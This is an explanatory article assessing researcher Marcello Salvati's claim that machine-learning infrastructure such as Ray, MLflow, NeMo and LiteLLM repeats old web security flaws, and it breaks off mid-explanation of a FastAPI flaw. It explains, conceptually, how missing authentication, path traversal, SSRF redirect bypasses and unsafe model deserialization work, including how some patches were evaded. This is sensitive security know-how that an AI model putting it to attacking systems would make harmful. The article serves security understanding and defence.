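# Marcello Salvati's argument that machine-learning tools repeat old web security mistakes

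## What does Marcello Salvati say about the security of machine-learning tools?

Marcello Salvati, known online as byt3bl33d3r, is an offensive security researcher, which means he attacks software, with permission, to find security flaws. In 2024, while working at the AI security company Protect AI, he argued that the software for building and running machine-learning models has largely the same problems that other networked software has had for about twenty years, and that people with ordinary web hacking skills can find them. He was mostly discussing AI infrastructure (the servers, frameworks and interfaces around a model) rather than the model itself.

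Salvati worked in conventional network security before moving to AI. *Marcello Salvati* (2019), a speaker biography from the Black Hat security conference, describes him as an analyst at Black Hills Information Security who wrote open-source attack tools such as CrackMapExec, SilentTrinity and DeathStar. He was particularly interested in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the users and computers on a company network. An earlier Black Hat biography lists him at the consultancy Coalfire.

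Salvati was a senior engineer and researcher at Protect AI. In *AI Threat Research*, an early 2024 episode of The MLSecOps Podcast, he described his job as mostly triage for huntr, the company's programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in open-source AI software. He and his colleague Dan McInerney were the first to look at each report. His generalisations therefore draw on many reports, but only ones that people chose to send to huntr.

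Protect AI also had a commercial interest in the subject. Former Amazon Web Services and Oracle employees founded the company in 2022, and SiliconANGLE's *Protect AI finds vulnerabilities in open-source AI and machine learning tools* (2024) says its products help organisations see, know and manage their machine-learning environments. Protect AI also produced the podcast. Its former chief executive, Ian Swanson, now leads AI security at Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, and McInerney has worked there since August 2025, according to Unit 42's *Dan McInerney*. It is unclear whether Salvati went with them.

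### What the tools do

McInerney explained how a model is built and used, with the example of one that predicts house prices. A developer opens a software library such as TensorFlow, creates a model object and trains it on data. The trained model then takes in new data and returns predictions, a step called inference.

A company that does this regularly will want MLOps tools, which are software for training, tracking, storing or serving machine-learning models. To build the house-price model, it could start with H2O-3, which sets up a web server where users upload data and get a model trained on it automatically, according to a report on flaws in such tools (Protect AI, 2023). If the training is too much for one machine, Ray, which also has a web interface, can spread the work over many. The company might then store and track the finished model in MLflow, which also has a web server.

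MLflow stores models as files, and Python's machine-learning libraries have long saved their models with a module called pickle. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, explains that pickle saves an object as a small program for rebuilding it, and that loading the file runs the program. Anyone who loads a stranger's model this way may be running the stranger's code, a flaw called unsafe deserialization. Most of the popular libraries now document the risk and have ways to block unexpected code by default.

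The last step is serving, which means making the model available to other software. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* gives the example of Seldon Core, which packages a model and wraps it in a standard API. Other programs use the API to send requests to the model. Nvidia's Triton Inference Server also deploys and runs models. An estate agent's website could now send the model the details of a house and get back a price.

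Each stage usually has a server that accepts requests, and often files, over a network. A web tester would ask the usual questions about that server, such as what it does with a file name supplied by a user and whether it authenticates requests (checks who is making them before acting on them).

### The argument on the podcast

When the host asked why anyone should care about the security of AI systems, Salvati said that AI is very new and has not had a security focus, which is normal for new technology. He thought AI differed from earlier technologies in how far it spreads. He said organisations will connect it to more and more of their other systems, and he expected these to include surgical robots within five or six years.

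McInerney explained why so much untested software was released. After ChatGPT appeared, chief executives wanted AI in everything. Engineers wrote small tools to help themselves at work and published them as open source. Other people came to rely on these side projects, which had not had any professional security testing. McInerney did not think the developers were stupid. A company that slows down to secure its product may lose the market to one that doesn't.

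Salvati agreed, and added that developers "aren't necessarily security experts" and might not consider security at all. McInerney then said that the machine-learning engineers he had met tended to study statistics or machine learning and stay in that field, whereas people elsewhere in software move between development, system administration and security testing. Salvati replied, "Exactly. Yeah." The theory that haste and narrow training produced the flaws is therefore mostly McInerney's, and on the podcast he based it on the engineers he knew.

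Salvati's remark about twenty years came later, when the conversation had turned to defence. He recommended basic security hygiene, above all an inventory of what software an organisation runs and where. He also thought that zero trust would help a lot (this means designing networks so that no machine gets access merely because it is already inside). But he had worked in defensive security, and in his experience organisations rarely know what is running on their own laptops, let alone have the means to redesign a network. To an extent, he said, these were "the same problems that we've been having for the last 20 years". In context, he was complaining about companies losing track of their software, and his remark applies only loosely to particular flaws in MLflow or Ray.

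Salvati addressed web flaws elsewhere in the same episode. He said that a tester does not need to be an AI engineer, because "basic web hacking skills" carry over, and that there is "almost no difference" for someone with a background in web testing or bug bounties. He suspected that many security researchers stayed away because they assumed they would need a "hardcore ML background".

He also said that 99% of what was on huntr was traditional network services and web applications. That number is a figure of speech and unreliable as a statistic, and the programme's rules raised the share of such reports. As McInerney pointed out moments later, huntr did not then pay for attacks on models themselves, so people had little reason to report them.

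Salvati did see one fundamental difference, which is that AI systems are "intended to be publicly exposed to an extent, on a wide scale". He thought this might bring additional worries later. McInerney saw a difference in how they handle files. An ordinary web application might take in a picture and store it somewhere safe, while a machine-learning service takes in masses of data and returns files. He therefore told newcomers to look first at uploads and downloads, where an attacker might overwrite a file or plant a malicious one. Salvati extended the point to user input in general, which these services accept almost everywhere because models need data.

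McInerney called all this "very different" from regular web applications, about two minutes after Salvati had said there was almost no difference. The two statements are compatible if Salvati was talking about the skills and McInerney about the number of openings. The most defensible version of the argument is probably that the mistakes are of an old kind, but machine-learning systems have many more places to make them.

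### Supply chains and prompts

When the host asked which risks were practical, however, Salvati named supply-chain attacks rather than web flaws. He said these attacks, which arrive through software or models an organisation takes from others, were probably the main concern. Even if a company keeps its inventory, restricts outgoing traffic and controls its environment perfectly, the danger still comes from something it doesn't control.

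This qualifies the rest of the argument, because testing a server for web flaws may not reveal that someone tampered with a model file before it arrived. How much depends on what Salvati meant by "supply chain". Protect AI used the term broadly, to include the open-source tools themselves, and in that sense an old web flaw in MLflow is already a supply-chain problem for everyone who installs it. His stated reason, lack of control, fits both the broad meaning and a narrower one.

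Prompt injection (text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions) came up mainly as a distraction. McInerney said that most customer calls began with a question about language models, but that "you're not going to get your network hacked through your LLM". He said attackers would go for the API in front of the model, and mentioned that Salvati had found a way to knock out services built with FastAPI, a popular framework for writing APIs. Salvati said a network could be hacked through its model if "you really messed up somewhere", and agreed "to an extent" with McInerney's claim that API security was essentially AI security.

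Those small hedges matter for attribution because the sweeping version of the claim is McInerney's. That version is also in some tension with Salvati's opening point. McInerney was talking about the customer-service chatbots that companies were considering in early 2024. His reassurance gets weaker if organisations keep connecting language models to other systems, because an attacker who controls a model's behaviour then has a route into those systems.

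### What he told the trade press

In June 2024, Salvati restated his case in SecurityInfoWatch's *On the frontlines of protecting AI*. In terms of infrastructure and supply chain, he said, "there really is no technical difference" between the methods used in traditional cyberattacks and in attacks on AI systems. He said attackers were now learning how to target AI systems, and he expected breaches to increase as they did.

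His example was ShadowRay, a campaign against organisations running Ray. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. It also notes that Ray's maker disputes the flaw because it never intended Ray to run outside a strictly controlled network. Salvati's forecast has held up, at least for Ray. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* reports significant renewed attacks since early November 2025 and counts more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from the thousands the company had seen earlier. Some of the 200,000 are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

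In the same article, Salvati says that traditional security tools are "not sufficient" for AI because machine-learning systems keep changing and the tools cannot inspect them. He adds that most organisations lack the skills and resources to find threats in their AI supply chain or manage an inventory of their AI systems. His view of traditional tools seems hard to reconcile with the claim of "no technical difference", since old defences would be expected to work against old attacks.

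A familiar attack can still succeed against a product that the defender's scanner doesn't cover. Protect AI's *ShadowRay*, a blog post about the campaign, reports that many professional vulnerability scanners had no checks for the flaws involved. But any scanner company can add a missing check, so the gap does little to show that AI needs its own security products. Protect AI sold such products, for seeing and managing an AI inventory. Salvati may well have been right about the gap, but this is the part of his case that most needs support from someone without a product to sell. His claim that ordinary web skills are enough does less for the company's sales, though it did help huntr to recruit.

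### Missing authentication and unsafe model files

Two of the most serious charges against MLOps tools are that they act on requests without authentication and that they load model files unsafely. Salvati makes neither charge in his own words in the podcast transcript or the SecurityInfoWatch article. When he mentions public exposure, he is talking about what AI systems are for, not their default settings.

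The statements about authentication come from the company as a whole. In its 2023 report, the company wrote that many of the tools come "out of the box" with flaws that can lead to a complete takeover, including some that let an attacker run code without logging in. The company also publishes ai-exploits, a collection of tools for testing AI software. Its opening statement, reprinted in Kali Linux Tutorials' *AI Exploits*, says that many of the attacks work "most often without the need for authentication".

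Protect AI makes the same criticism in its blog post on ShadowRay, saying that flaws in AI infrastructure can lead to system takeovers and stolen data, "frequently without the need for authentication". The post is also written as "we" and does not mention Salvati. It credits the independent researcher Sierra Haex with the key discovery that Ray allows code execution without authentication. Salvati would probably agree with all of this. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / protectai / ai-exploits issue stats* shows five proposed code changes to ai-exploits from byt3bl33d3r, more than from any other contributor.

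Salvati's views on unsafe model files are harder to establish. He and McInerney were the guests on *AI Security*, a late 2024 episode of The MLSecOps Podcast about flaws in model files and Vulnhuntr, a program that uses language models to search code for vulnerabilities. Both also took part in the podcast's *Practical Offensive and Adversarial ML for Red Teams* (2024), which included a discussion of malicious software inside models. The published summaries of the two episodes describe what the group discussed and attribute no view on deserialization to Salvati.

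## Which old web flaws appear in these tools, and how do they work?

### Missing authentication in Ray

Protect AI's complaint about missing authentication is easiest to check against Ray. Ray runs programs, called jobs, that users send to a cluster (a group of machines that act as one). Before version 2.52.0, Ray had no built-in way to check who had sent a job, so anyone who could reach the job interface over a network could run their own code on the cluster. This is called remote code execution, and it is one of the most serious things a flaw can allow. Attackers usually have to trick software into running their code, but Oligo Security wrote that the attackers here "just used Ray's features as designed".

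Web developers have known for decades that the fix is to refuse requests by default and accept only those with a valid credential.

According to Protect AI, Sierra Haex and Dan McInerney set aside an afternoon to look at Ray and found several serious flaws in less than an hour. Ray's maintainers classed the reports as informational because the behaviour followed from Ray's design, but they quickly fixed most of the problems. They did not fix the open job interface, which is tracked as CVE-2023-48022 (a CVE is a public identifier for one known flaw).

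According to its security documentation, Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it" and does not distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of malicious software, so whoever deploys Ray has to isolate it. This reasoning has some merit, because a tool that exists to run users' code can hardly filter out the harmful code, and a missing login matters much less on a network that really is closed. But it doesn't explain why Ray should run arbitrary code for strangers, and many users put their clusters on the internet despite the warnings.

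The maintainers' position also affected administrators, who normally respond to a CVE by installing a fixed version. No fixed version existed for this one, so they had to rearrange their networks instead.

The attackers in the original ShadowRay campaign wanted computing power and sensitive data, according to MITRE's *C0045 enterprise layer*, a machine-readable record of their methods. The group behind the renewed attacks of November 2025, which called itself IronErn440, mostly mined cryptocurrency. It sent each exposed cluster a job that used Ray's own scheduler to start the malware on every machine. It kept processor use to about 60% so the owners would not notice. The hijacked machines checked GitLab, a site for hosting code, for new instructions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November. By 10 November the group was working from a GitHub repository. It lost that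 repository a week later and opened another the same day.

Oligo Security thinks the operation may have begun as early as September 2024. It also saw rival gangs shutting down each other's mining programs on the same clusters. Toyama reported in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (January 2026) that established botnet families (malware that links hijacked computers into a network) were using the flaw too.

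Ray added authentication in version 2.52.0, using a token, a secret that every machine and user of a cluster has to present. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, says the check covers requests from users and traffic between Ray's own components, except for some communication inside a single machine. The check was optional at first, and Ray's design document *Token Authentication* still gave "disabled" as the default in May 2026.

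According to Ray's user guide, Ray will turn on authentication by default for local clusters in version 2.59 and for all clusters in 2.61. The current release in July 2026 was 2.56.1, according to the release listing *github ray-project/ray ray-2.56.1*, so clusters set up that summer had no authentication unless someone turned it on. From 2.61, according to the development version of Ray's guide, a cluster's main machine will not start without a token unless the operator turns the check off. If the check is off, the machine will log a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code.

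The token is a fairly crude form of authentication. Everyone on a cluster shares the same token, so it blocks outsiders but cannot be used to distinguish between users. It never expires, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Still, whatever the maintainers think of the CVE, they have adopted the usual web fix for it, although clusters that are not upgraded will remain without that fix.

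### Path traversal and forged requests in MLflow

Path traversal is a flaw that lets a user-supplied file name reach files outside the intended folder. Suppose a server shares files from one folder by adding the name the user asks for to the folder's location and opening the result. File systems have a shorthand for "the folder above", so a name that repeats it enough times leads out of the folder and into the rest of the disk. The long-known remedy is to work out where the path leads, and only then check that the location is inside the permitted folder.

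MLflow had a version of this problem in which the user could also choose the folder. Someone who registers a new version of a model tells MLflow where the model's files are. In early 2023 MLflow accepted almost any location, so an attacker could give one of the server's system folders as the location and then download a file from it. This flaw, CVE-2023-1177, also exposed files on other machines that MLflow was connected to. CVE-2023-1176 was a related "blind" flaw, meaning the attacker could not see the file's contents.

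An attacker who can read any file on a server can often gain further access, because servers keep login keys and cloud credentials in files. Protect AI's *AIØD*, which announced the two flaws, warns that they could let an attacker take over the whole system or the company's cloud account. Protect AI's scan found more than 800 MLflow servers open to the public. The maintainers began working on fixes as soon as they heard about the flaws, and fixed CVE-2023-1177 in version 2.2.1 and CVE-2023-1176 in version 2.2.2.

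The repair of CVE-2023-1177 didn't hold. Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023) gives the sequence:

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Protect AI's original report became public. MLflow's patch rejected locations that looked like a path from the top of the disk. |
| 27 March | A huntr user got past the patch by adding a dot, the shorthand for "this folder". The path looked different to the check but led to the same place. |
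| 20 April | A GitHub user reported another way round, which added upward steps to the end of a remote storage address. It exposed files on the storage server only. |

The maintainers patched each bypass, and Protect AI praised their speed and confirmed that version 2.2.3 stopped all the publicly known attacks. Working quickly may have been part of the problem, since each early patch blocked the example at hand but left the underlying mistake in place. MLflow was checking the text of a location, which the file system then interpreted by its own rules. The same location can be written in many ways, so a filter that looks for bad spellings will probably miss one.

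Protect AI called the flaws "AI Zero Days" (a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists) and wrote of a new threat surface. In the same announcement, it compared MLflow with WordPress, Jenkins and Tomcat, ordinary server programs that organisations also tend to install first and secure later. The comparison is more accurate than the label, because the flaw would work the same way on a server that had nothing to do with machine learning. Machine learning affects what an intruder can steal, such as a model that was expensive to train.

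MLflow had a similar flaw involving web addresses in 2026. CVE-2026-64849 is a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. This is useful to an attacker because the server can usually reach internal systems that outsiders can't. For example, a rented cloud machine can often reach an internal service that gives temporary credentials to any program on the machine that requests them.

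The usual defence is to check the address before sending the request, and to refuse the request if the address points to something internal. MLflow checked the address only once. Any web server may answer a request with a redirect, which is an instruction to try a different address. An attacker could therefore supply a harmless-looking address on their own server, which would pass the check, and then redirect MLflow to an internal address that it did not check. The remedy is to repeat the check at every redirect or refuse to follow redirects. Restricting which addresses the server can contact also limits the damage if the check fails.

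As in 2023, MLflow approved the text the user entered, but something else determined the location it pointed to. Experienced web testers routinely look for this flaw, which is good evidence for Salvati's view that their skills carry over to machine-learning tools.

### Model files that run code

Pickle files are open to unsafe deserialization because their instructions for rebuilding an object can tell Python to call a named function with particular inputs. Some objects can only be rebuilt this way. By default, the function can be almost anything Python can import, including one that runs system commands. An attacker only has to add such an instruction to a model file and wait for someone to load it. Pickle is working as its designers intended, so the victim's software has no bug in the usual sense.

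Web applications written in Java and PHP had the same problem with their own formats for saved objects. The standard advice is to use a format that can hold only data, and never to load files in other formats from an untrusted source.

Machine-learning developers have largely taken that advice. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, developed a format called safetensors. It stores a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and one block of descriptive text. The format has no place for code that would run when the file is loaded. PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries, still uses pickle inside its files, but according to Unit 42, PyTorch now loads only the weights by default. If a user turns pickle loading on, PyTorch accepts functions only from an approved list.

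However, software can't rebuild a model from weights alone. It also needs a record of which components to create and how to configure them. Many developers store this record in metadata, in the model file or next to it, and use a tool called Hydra to read it. Hydra takes the name of a component from the metadata and creates that component.

Unit 42 found that three libraries passed this metadata to Hydra without checking it: NeMo from Nvidia, Uni2TS from Salesforce, and FlexTok from Apple and a Swiss university laboratory. The developers seem to have overlooked that Hydra accepts the name of any function as well as component names. An attacker could name a function that runs code and supply the code as its input, much as with pickle. Uni2TS and FlexTok worked only with safetensors, so users had good reason to think these two libraries were safe. The flaw in NeMo appears to date from at least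 2020, and by January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in NeMo's format.

Unit 42 told the developers about the flaws in April 2025, and all three libraries now have fixes. As of December 2025, it knew of no real attack that used the flaws. Unit 42's parent company sells the scanner that found them, but Nvidia and Salesforce each issued a CVE rated High, so there is evidence beyond the seller's own claims. It is less clear how common the problem is. Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way, but a library can use Hydra safely if it limits what Hydra may create.

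The repairs ran into the same difficulty as MLflow's. Hydra's developers wrote a list of forbidden function names, but an attacker can evade it by using another name for the same function. Their documentation warns users not to rely on the list alone. Nvidia's fix for NeMo is better because it looks up what a name refers to and checks whether that is an expected component.

A file in a safer format can still be dangerous if the software that reads it treats part of it as instructions. The risk is smaller than it was when every model was a pickle file and libraries loaded any file they were given. But a security team that banned pickle and allowed safetensors would have let the Uni2TS and FlexTok attacks through.

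### How many servers are exposed?

Most of the server flaws above matter far more if strangers can reach the server, which can happen in two ways. Some programs accept connections from any network as soon as they start, so installing one on a machine with a public address is enough to expose it. Others listen only to the machine they run on, so strangers can reach them only if an operator changes a setting or forwards traffic to them. The developer is mainly responsible for the exposure in the first case and the operator in the second, although a developer who leaves out authentication makes the operator's mistake much more harmful.

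Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, therefore describes Ollama's public exposure as the combined result of individual deployment decisions. An outside scan shows only that a server responds, so it usually cannot show whether a default setting or the operator exposed it.

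*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private internet connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where AI software accepts requests). Only 2% of them had an HTTP authentication gate.

An HTTP gate generally means that the server itself requires credentials before it will answer. Many products instead show a login page to anyone who visits and protect everything behind it. A test for an HTTP gate could easily count such a product as having none, so the 2% figure doesn't show that strangers can use the other 98%.

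Intruder, a security company, sent the word "Hello" to over 5,000 exposed Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered without asking for a login, so anyone could use them. That figure is probably a minimum, because an open server may fail to reply if it is overloaded or can't load its model. Intruder says the problem is growing, since Cisco found 18% of exposed servers misconfigured in the same way in September 2025. The two companies scanned different samples, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend, though even 18% is a lot of servers.

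Another very old mistake, mostly the operator's, is leaving an example password in place, which can make a login nearly worthless. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an organisation's requests to various AI providers and holds the keys to its accounts with them. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted an example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). These servers had authentication, so a survey that checked only for a login might have counted them as protected.

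LiteLLM has also had an SQL injection flaw, CVE-2026-42208, that attackers can exploit without logging in, and Censys reports that they are doing so. SQL injection is an old web flaw in which a program mixes a user's input into a database command, and the database treats part of the input as instructions. The number of exposed LiteLLM servers nearly doubled in nine months.

The broadest count also comes from Censys, which scans all of IPv4, the older and more widely used internet address system. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found AI-related software exposed on 164,088 servers in October 2025 and on 267,915 by July 2026, a 63% increase. Censys sells tools for managing exposure, but it notes that exposure doesn't prove a server is vulnerable.

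More than two fifths of those servers run n8n, a tool for automating office workflows that is now marketed for AI. It is quite different from the MLOps tools Salvati and McInerney discussed, but it is valuable to attackers because it stores credentials for the systems it connects. Censys could read the version number on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those, about 77,000 servers, were running a release with at least one critical flaw. The version number shows that the owner has not upgraded, but not whether an attacker could reach the flawed part.

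The Censys figures also cast doubt on Oligo Security's November 2025 count of exposed Ray servers, which is more than 200,000 in one part of its report and 230,000 in another. A month earlier, Censys had found fewer servers than that for all AI software combined. In July 2026, the second most common product in its data, an AI assistant called OpenClaw, had under 57,000 servers, less than half as many as n8n. If Censys counted Ray at all, it found far fewer Ray servers than Oligo had. Oligo took its count from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, and decoys in Shodan's results could explain much of the gap. The attacks on Ray are well documented, but Oligo's count is too unreliable to show how many real clusters are at risk.

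## Does hurried data-science development explain the flaws?

Salvati and McInerney blamed the flaws on haste and on engineers who had little contact with security work. Two features of the tools may also contribute. Machine-learning software handles more files and user input than most web applications do, and much of it runs users' code on purpose, so a missing login does more damage. All four explanations could be true, but they require different remedies. A secure coding course would help an engineer who had never heard of path traversal, but it wouldn't relieve a company's pressure to release quickly.

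### Haste

McInerney's explanation about untested side projects fits the best-known cases badly, because companies made those tools. Anyscale develops Ray, Nvidia develops NeMo, and Databricks, a large data company, created MLflow. If the rush began with ChatGPT in late 2022, some of the flaws also seem too old to have come from it. NeMo's flaw appears to predate ChatGPT, and MLflow has loaded PyTorch models unsafely since version 0.5.0, released in 2018, according to GitLab's list of known MLflow flaws, *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package*.

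His point about commercial pressure has better support. Several of MLflow's 2026 flaws were in features that the existing access checks did not cover. Operators can set MLflow to require a login, but in versions up to 3.9.0 the check on one part of the server covered only one group of addresses, so anyone could reach the others without logging in, including the one that runs jobs. A logged-in user with no permissions could also read traces (records of what a model did) from other people's experiments.

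A hurried team might well forget to extend a check to a new feature, but a patient team might too if its software needed a separate check for every feature. Testing whether hurry causes the flaws would require comparing release schedules with flaw rates across many projects, and there seems to be no such study.

### Training

On The MLSecOps Podcast, Salvati called the lack of shared knowledge between specialists "one of the big issues". He advised machine-learning engineers to talk to their security colleagues and take secure coding classes. JFrog also argues that AI experts are usually not security experts. Most web developers aren't either, so a lack of expertise explains the flaws only if machine-learning engineers know less about security than other programmers do. McInerney based that claim on the engineers he had met, and JFrog based it on a count of CVEs.

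The evidence from the code is mixed. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) describes some of the 22 flaws the company found in 15 machine-learning projects. One was in Deep Lake, a database for AI, which put a user-supplied dataset name straight into a system command. Training would probably have prevented this textbook mistake.

The developers of Weave, a tool for tracking language-model applications, clearly knew about path traversal. They wrote a check that the requested file was inside the permitted folder, and they sent files with a function designed to prevent the flaw. But they checked the path without first working out where it led, and they gave the function the whole disk as its permitted folder. As a result, any logged-in user could read any file on the server.

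Developers of ordinary software make these mistakes too. Jenkins is an older tool for automatically building and testing software. In 2019 it had a path traversal flaw in file parameters, a feature for attaching files to a job, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.jenkins-Ci.main/Jenkins-Core package*. In August 2026 Jenkins (2026) announced another path traversal flaw in the same feature, and a flaw in unpacking archives that an earlier repair had only partly fixed. MLflow's failed repairs are therefore weak evidence that its developers were unusually ignorant of security.

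### Files and code

Some of the flaws probably come from the work these tools do. Model files can be very large, so MLflow has a separate route for uploading them in pieces. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-2651*, an entry in a Croatian database of flaws, this route did not check permissions on individual files, so an attacker could overwrite another user's model. A tool that handled only small files wouldn't have needed the route, and its developers would have had one fewer place to forget a check. Jenkins has some of the same flaws, which may be because it also takes files and archives from many users, in which case the cause is handling files, whatever they contain.

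A platform's ability to run users' code mainly affects how serious its flaws are. JFrog examined six popular open-source platforms and found that three of them (Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow), in their default configuration, let anyone who could reach them over a network run code through their pipeline feature. A missing login on a photo-sharing site might expose the photos, but on these platforms it gives an attacker control of the server.

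The same applies to cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser. The damage is usually limited to what that user can do on the site. But many data scientists work in JupyterLab, a web application that runs Python code from the browser, so a script there can take over the machine that hosts JupyterLab.

Developers can still build such tools safely. KServe and Seldon Core both serve models that may contain code. JFrog found that KServe isolated each model well, while Seldon Core put all its models in one container (a closed-off environment for running software), where a malicious model could steal or alter the others. Jenkins is also designed to run users' code, but the five flaws in its core software announced in August 2026 generally require an attacker to have some access already, so the need to run code doesn't explain a missing login like Ray's.

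### MLflow and Jenkins

JFrog's best-known evidence is a 2024 comparison that counted 15 critical CVEs in MLflow over two years and only two in Jenkins. MLflow had 38 when CVEs rated high were included. JFrog said such data "easily verified" its view that machine-learning platforms had many flaws because they were new and their makers were not security experts. But MLflow differs from Jenkins in both respects, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

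The GitLab lists allow a newer count, but they cover flaws of every severity, so that count does not directly update JFrog's figures. The MLflow list runs to late June 2026.

| Year | MLflow | Jenkins core |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 22 | 5 |
| 2025 | 6 | 9 |
| 2026 (part of the year) | 17 | 2 |

MLflow has far more entries overall, but Jenkins had more in 2025. Changes in how many people were looking for flaws, and in when they published them, are a more plausible reason for the swings in yearly counts than MLflow's developers becoming careful for a year and then careless again.

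About three quarters of MLflow's 22 entries for 2024 come from two underlying problems. Nine concern unsafe deserialization, mostly with one entry for each type of model. Another eight concern path traversal, and several of those are new ways around earlier fixes.

Money affects the counts as well. Huntr's bounties give researchers a reason to choose MLflow over a comparable tool outside the programme. Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* also let its staff overrule a maintainer who doesn't want to issue a CVE. Most of the Jenkins core flaws announced in August also came through a bounty programme, which the European Commission sponsors. However, more reports don't always mean more real flaws. In *huntr.com discontinued*, the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, explains that it stopped accepting reports through huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality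 imploded".

The total also depends on who keeps the list and what it covers. Corgea, a security company, lists 100 advisories for MLflow, about twice as many as GitLab has for the years since 2023. GitLab's Jenkins list leaves out a cross-site scripting flaw that Jenkins (2026) announced in February. It also excludes plugins, which provide much of what Jenkins does. The August announcement had 18 CVEs in plugins and five in the core.

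Even a perfect list of CVEs wouldn't explain why MLflow has had many serious flaws. A large project has more code that can contain mistakes, a popular one attracts more researchers, and the developers of an old one have had time to remove the obvious flaws. The list would also omit some of the worst problems, because most of the missing logins that JFrog describes did not receive a CVE.

### Comparing AI projects with other software

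Ayala and Garcia (2025) made a broader comparison in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, a poster of preliminary results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They used 6,427 reports from huntr. The AI reports date from September 2023 to February 2025, after Protect AI had bought huntr and limited it to AI software. The reports on other software date from before that change.

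Path traversal was the most common flaw in the AI projects, at 11.3%. Improper access control followed at 7.6%, then denial of service (making a service unavailable) at 5.9%, command injection at 5.5% and stored cross-site scripting at 4.2%. These are conventional flaws, and Ayala and Garcia note that they do not match expert lists of machine-learning risks. This supports Salvati's claim that web security skills also apply to machine-learning tools.

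As a rough baseline, an earlier study by the same group, *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025), found that cross-site scripting made up 20.4% of a sample of 250 bounty reports with CVEs. The lower share in AI projects and the prominence of path traversal are what one would expect of tools that mostly handle files. But the two studies sampled and classified reports differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

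The AI flaws were also more severe. In Ayala and Garcia's data, 23.6% had a critical rating, compared with 8.9% of the flaws in general open-source software in the earlier study. This fits the idea that flaws do more damage in software that runs code. Huntr pays more for AI flaws than it used to pay for others, and more for severe flaws than for minor ones, so some of the difference may come from what researchers chose to report.

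Maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the AI flaws and 99.7% of the others. Ayala and Garcia take this as a sign that AI flaws are more complex to fix, but the comparison is probably unfair, because the gap may largely reflect a change in huntr's rules. Their earlier paper says that the public could not see a reported flaw until the maintainers had fixed it. If unfixed reports stayed hidden, nearly every visible report would describe a fixed flaw. Huntr now normally publishes reports after 90 days, and the AI reports took 85.7 days on average to close. A repair rate of about half is still much worse than McInerney suggested in 2024, when he said that "pretty much all of them get fixed".

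Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, studied what developers discuss rather than what bounty hunters report. They collected about 2.2 million posts from GitHub and Hugging Face, trained a language model that identified 312,868 as being about security, and read and classified a sample of 753 of those. Only 320 of the full set mentioned a CVE, so CVE counts miss nearly all of this discussion, although many of the posts do not describe a new flaw.

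Ordinary software problems made up 62% of the issues in the sample, and problems with outside tools and services another 22%. Models accounted for 11% and data for 5%. The largest group was compatibility problems, such as a program crashing on an unfamiliar file type, which many security researchers would not count as security issues. Excluding that group, software and outside tools still account for about 80%. Unsafe deserialization came up 85 times.

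The study is good evidence that developers of AI projects mostly have conventional security problems. It did not include other kinds of software, so it can't show that AI developers have more of these problems than other developers do.

### Is this normal for new software?

Salvati remarks that new technology normally lacks a security focus, which suggests that the flaws come from the tools being new rather than from data-science development. If he is right, other new software should have had similar flaws, whoever wrote it.

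Some tools made by general software developers had similar flaws. Until version 2.0 in 2016, a new installation of Jenkins had its security turned off, so anyone who could reach it could run code, much as with Ray. In early 2017, attackers wiped thousands of databases running on MongoDB, which had become popular quickly in the early 2010s, because their owners had put them on the internet without a password. These two well-known cases show that a tool can become popular without a login even when data scientists had nothing to do with it, though they are too few to show how often this happens. On this evidence, the newness of the tools explains the flaws better than their origin in data science.

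Hurried development does not fully explain the flaws. MLflow is eight years old, and researchers were still finding missing access checks in it in 2026. Part of the reason may be that its developers keep adding features, so some of its code is always new. AI tools also let researchers search old code faster, so a rising count of reported flaws may include years-old mistakes.

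## Should offensive researchers turn to AI infrastructure?

Salvati thinks they should. He argues that web testers don't need a machine-learning background and that open-source projects benefit when many people look at them. On The MLSecOps Podcast, he said that having 10,000 people examine a project was "guaranteed" to speed up its whole security process almost immediately, and that this was especially valuable to developers with no security background.

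McInerney added that every project on huntr was open source, so a tester who noticed something odd could read the code to find out why. Many other bounty programmes cover closed products, where the tester has to guess.

### The FastAPI flaw

The FastAPI flaw that McInerney credited Salvati with finding is a good example of what researchers can do with ordinary skills. Protect AI also credits Salvati, under his handle byt3bl33d3r, and adds that he built on the work of a huntr researcher called nicecatch2000.

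A web request that carries data usually has a Content-Type header, which gives the data's format. When a service accepted form data, FastAPI used a small library called python-multipart to read this header. The library did this with a regular expression, a pattern that describes what the text should look like.

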